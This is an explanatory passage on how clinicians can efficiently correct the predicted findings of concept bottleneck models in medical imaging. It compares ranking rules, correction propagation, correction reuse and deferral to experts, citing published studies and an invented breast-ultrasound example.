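If inspecting takes most of the time, clinicians can save time by inspecting fewer findings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which ones to inspect. In its experiments, the software picked a finding and replaced the predicted value with the reference label, whether or not the prediction was wrong. Such studies therefore count every check as a "correction", even when the prediction was already right.

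The simplest rule for choosing which finding to correct is to pick one at random. Another is to pick the most uncertain finding, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. A third is to pick the finding whose correction is expected to change the diagnosis most. For each finding, the software runs the diagnosis step with the value set to 0 and again with it set to 1, measures how much the diagnosis changes each time, and averages the two changes, weighted by the model's predicted probability of each value.

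On the bird photographs, with 112 findings, halving the model's error took 43 checks in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain findings were checked first. On photographs of skin disease, with 22 findings, checking findings in order of expected change worked best, but its advantage over random order was smaller. After the researchers had corrected every finding, the error rate on the skin images was still around 29%.

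Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the cost of a question to the ranking:

score = α × uncertainty + β × effect on the diagnosis − γ × cost

Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate the score of every finding that nobody has checked yet.
2. Ask the clinician about the finding with the highest score.
3. Enter her answer and run the diagnosis step again.
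4. Repeat until the next question would exceed the budget for the case.

Developers choose the weights α, β and γ by trying different values on a separate set of cases. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues set the costs at 1, 3 and 10 after consulting experts. Easy findings, such as a medical device visible in the chest, need no expert, while the hardest need a radiologist. These costs are judgements about difficulty, and all the answers came from the dataset's labels. With five questions per case, the method did better than asking questions in a fixed order on bird images, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. The paper gives this advantage as 5–10% in the abstract but 20–25% in the results.

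The bird results probably make ranking look better than it would in a clinic, because photographs of the same species usually share the same reference findings. When Shin and colleagues kept each photograph's original annotations, checking findings at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error at all. Noise in those annotations may be part of the reason, but lesions with the same diagnosis also differ from one another, and one person's reading of them is noisy too.

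A ranking can also select a finding that nobody can see in the image. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the method selected the shape of a bird's wings, which were closed, and the colour under its tail, which was in shadow. The dataset had values for both because it stored what was typical for the species. A person looking at the same photograph might have to guess.

The software needs a "can't tell" button that leaves the predicted value unchanged. Researchers have commonly entered 0, meaning absent, when a feature isn't visible. When Shin and colleagues did this on bird photographs for which the model had predicted every finding correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

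### An example with two lesions

The rules can select different findings to check, as in the invented breast-ultrasound model. Its weights are 2.5 for an irregular margin, 1.2 for a non-parallel orientation and 0.8 for shadowing. The table gives the predicted value of each finding for two new lesions, and how many percentage points checking that finding would move the probability of cancer on average.

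| Finding | First lesion: predicted value | Average movement | Second lesion: predicted value | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin | 0.3 | 23 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Non-parallel orientation | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Shadowing | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 |

For the first lesion, the model gives a probability of cancer of 0.56. The shadowing is the most uncertain finding, since its value is exactly 0.5. But if the radiologist checks the margin, the probability will rise by 0.32 if the margin is irregular and fall by 0.19 if it isn't. The model puts the chance of an irregular margin at 0.3, so the average movement is:

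0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.19 ≈ 0.23

Checking the margin would move the diagnosis more than twice as far as checking the shadowing, although the model is surer about the margin. (Chauhan and colleagues' formula averages the two outcomes before comparing them with the current probability, so rises and falls partly cancel. The margin would still have the largest effect, but of only about 3 points.)

Neither rule depends on what happens to the patient. Every probability this model can give is high enough to warrant a biopsy, so none of the three checks is worth the radiologist's time if the only decision is whether to do a biopsy. It would be more useful to rank the checks by how likely each is to change the next step in the patient's care.

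The second lesion differs only in its margin, which the encoder gives a 0.02 probability of being irregular. If the margin is in fact irregular, correcting it would raise the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.88, far more than any other check could. Yet both rules rank the margin last, because they rely on the encoder's estimate that it is very unlikely to be irregular.

### Errors the model is sure about

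Confident errors of this kind seem to be common. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that builds a short list of findings for each image. The method adds one finding at a time until the diagnosis is clear, leaves undecided any finding on which the encoder is too uncertain, and finally drops listed findings that don't affect the result. Across five sets of medical images, the lists averaged only about two findings.

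Of the correct diagnoses, 9.6% were based on at least one wrong finding. The method had already set aside the uncertain findings, so the encoder's confidence in these wrong ones had appeared fairly high. On breast ultrasound, about 27% of all the lists of findings contained a wrong one.

Other methods did worse. For the strongest of them, which ignored uncertainty, 27.1% of correct diagnoses rested on a wrong finding, compared with about 30% and 33% for two methods that took uncertainty into account. Avoiding uncertain findings therefore does not guarantee avoiding wrong ones. The experiment involved no clinicians, so it shows how many errors a ranking could leave behind but not how many a person would catch.

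Short lists like these also take less time to check. But part of the improvement in reliability comes simply from showing fewer findings that could be wrong.

Rankings of which findings to correct may be least reliable when the model is least accurate. Shin and colleagues found that when inputs were very noisy, choosing findings by uncertainty became less effective than some other rules. They suspect that a very inaccurate encoder's uncertainty no longer tracks its errors. A hospital with a new scanner could face this problem just when its radiologists need to correct more findings.

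When findings are ranked by uncertainty, a radiologist must decide how much attention to give those lower on the list. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the 200 least certain include 60 of the errors. At 3.5 seconds per finding, she can inspect those 200 in about 12 minutes, or 12 seconds per error. The other 800 would take her 47 minutes and contain 40 errors, or 70 seconds per error. Skipping them would save time but leave 40% of the errors in place.

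If the software highlights some findings, a clinician may stop looking at the others without deciding to, as some pathologists who used xPath did.

As a safeguard, the software could add a few randomly chosen confident findings to the list she checks. If she inspects 40 of the 800 unflagged findings, she should expect to find about two errors. Over many cases, the hospital would learn how often confident findings are wrong and could widen the list if necessary. Al-Dajani and colleagues suggest another use for confidence scores. When a doctor overrides a high-confidence answer from the model, the software could request a second review, because either the doctor or the model has made a surprising mistake.

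### Spreading one correction to related findings

Some methods try to get more from each correction. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting the finding for margin doesn't change the finding for shape, even though the two are often related. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a standard model needed an average of 13 corrections per bird photograph to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%. They attribute much of this effort to treating the findings as independent.

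Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the encoder to predict how the findings vary together as well as their values. It treats the findings' log-odds as jointly normal, which gives a simple rule for updating the shape after a correction to the margin:

new log-odds of shape = old log-odds of shape + b × (corrected log-odds of margin − old log-odds of margin)

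Here b is the covariance of the two findings divided by the variance of the margin. In the version of the invented model where margin and shape share the weight of 2.5 equally and both start at 0.1, correcting the margin alone raised the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.65. If b is 0.6 and the software treats "irregular" as a probability of 0.9 when it updates other findings, the log-odds of the margin rise by 4.4 and those of the shape by 2.6. The value for an irregular shape then goes from 0.1 to 0.61, and the probability of cancer becomes 0.78, much closer to the 0.85 that two separate corrections would have given.

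The size of the initial change matters because every related finding moves in proportion to it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose corrected log-odds that always move toward the clinician's answer but stay within a plausible range. Otherwise, an extreme correction could outweigh the information the encoder extracted from the image.

Singhi and colleagues use a small neural network instead of a formula. After each correction, the network takes the full list of findings and returns new values for those not yet corrected, while the software keeps the clinician's entries. To train it, they simulated sequences of corrections and rewarded updated lists that matched the annotations. In some tests, the network reduced the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

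Neither team used medical images in its main experiments, and the bird data again suit the method unusually well because they are more uniform than lesions. If the shape in the invented example really is regular, the right probability is 0.62, so spreading the correction has moved the model's probability in the wrong direction, from 0.65 to 0.78.

The radiologist may already have looked at the shape and agreed with the model. Because she changed nothing, the software has no record of her agreement and may overwrite the value. A tool that spreads corrections therefore needs to let clinicians confirm a finding as well as change it, and it should show which values it has changed. Confirming findings and checking those changes take some of the time that spreading was meant to save.

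*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a later design in which correcting a finding also updates the unnamed values in a side channel that are statistically related to it. In principle, this addresses the fault in Verghese and colleagues' artificial model, whose side channel still reflected the encoder's old value after a correction.

### Using a correction again

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds two memories to a model so that a clinician's correction can be reused in similar cases. One stores encoded versions of cases in which the model got both the diagnosis and too many findings wrong. The other stores the corrections people made. The software then compares each new case with the stored mistakes. If the distance to one is below a threshold, the software can warn the clinician or apply the old correction automatically.

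With a loose threshold, the software reuses more corrections but applies some to lesions that only look similar. Reuse can save a lot of work, since one correction might serve 20 later patients, but if the radiologist was wrong, the software could repeat her mistake for all of them. The first memory also depends on knowing which diagnoses were wrong, and a hospital may not learn that until a biopsy result arrives.

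Sometimes it is better to remove the cause of an error than to keep correcting it. In the study of Cancer Copilot, 36.6% of the real corrections to the answers involved dates. In one case, the language model had placed a 56-year-old patient above 65. Al-Dajani and colleagues plan to have ordinary software do the date calculations, which would spare doctors more than a third of their corrections without any memory or ranking.

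### Leaving some findings to the model

More checking does not always improve the diagnosis, because the person checking also makes mistakes. For its robot experiment, *Measuring What Matters* simulated an expert who was right about each finding 80% of the time. The software selected which findings the expert checked, starting with the uncertain ones most likely to change the answer. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

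| Findings corrected per robot | Perfect answers | Expert who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All uncertain findings | 92.0% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first question to the simulated expert. After that, its mistakes outweighed the errors it fixed, so more checks would have cost a hospital more and produced a worse result.

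Overall accuracy was a poor basis for choosing who should do the checking. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect answers, compared with 42% for the expert. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the finding that most often needed correcting.

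The same researchers propose a measure that subtracts the cost of checking from its benefit:

work saved = share of cases the model decides − share of findings a person checks

One test of this kind of correction used Sudoku boards, where each of the 27 findings states whether a row, column or block follows the rules. The model decided a board only when it was confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy. On blurred images, it decided 70.6% of the boards when a person checked up to three findings on each doubtful board, and 88.5% when the person checked all 27. The work saved was 66.6% both times, because the extra checking cancelled out the extra decisions. The measure counts every check as the same amount of work unless researchers weight them differently, and a radiologist's checks would vary in effort.

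The best finding to send to a clinician is one that she judges better than the model does, by enough to justify her time. In the general approach, called learning to defer, the software learns from past cases when to use the model's answer and when to ask a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies this approach to corrections by experts who are sometimes wrong, and tests it with separate experts for the findings and for the final answer.

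Suppose the model has an 85% chance of being right about a lesion's margin and the radiologist has a 92% chance. For the features behind the lesion, the model's chance is 70% and hers is 68%. Ranking findings by the model's uncertainty would select the features behind the lesion for her to check, though her answer there is slightly more likely to be wrong than the model's. A rule for deferring to her would select the margin, where she is more likely than the model to be right.

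Real models may present the same choice. In the study by Bunnell and colleagues, both the model and the radiologists had trouble with the features behind the lesion, so software that ranks findings by uncertainty would probably send radiologists to those features most often. To avoid this, the software needs an estimate of how reliable each radiologist is on each finding. That estimate is hard to get for the features behind a lesion, because the only standard for checking a radiologist's answers may be another radiologist's opinion.
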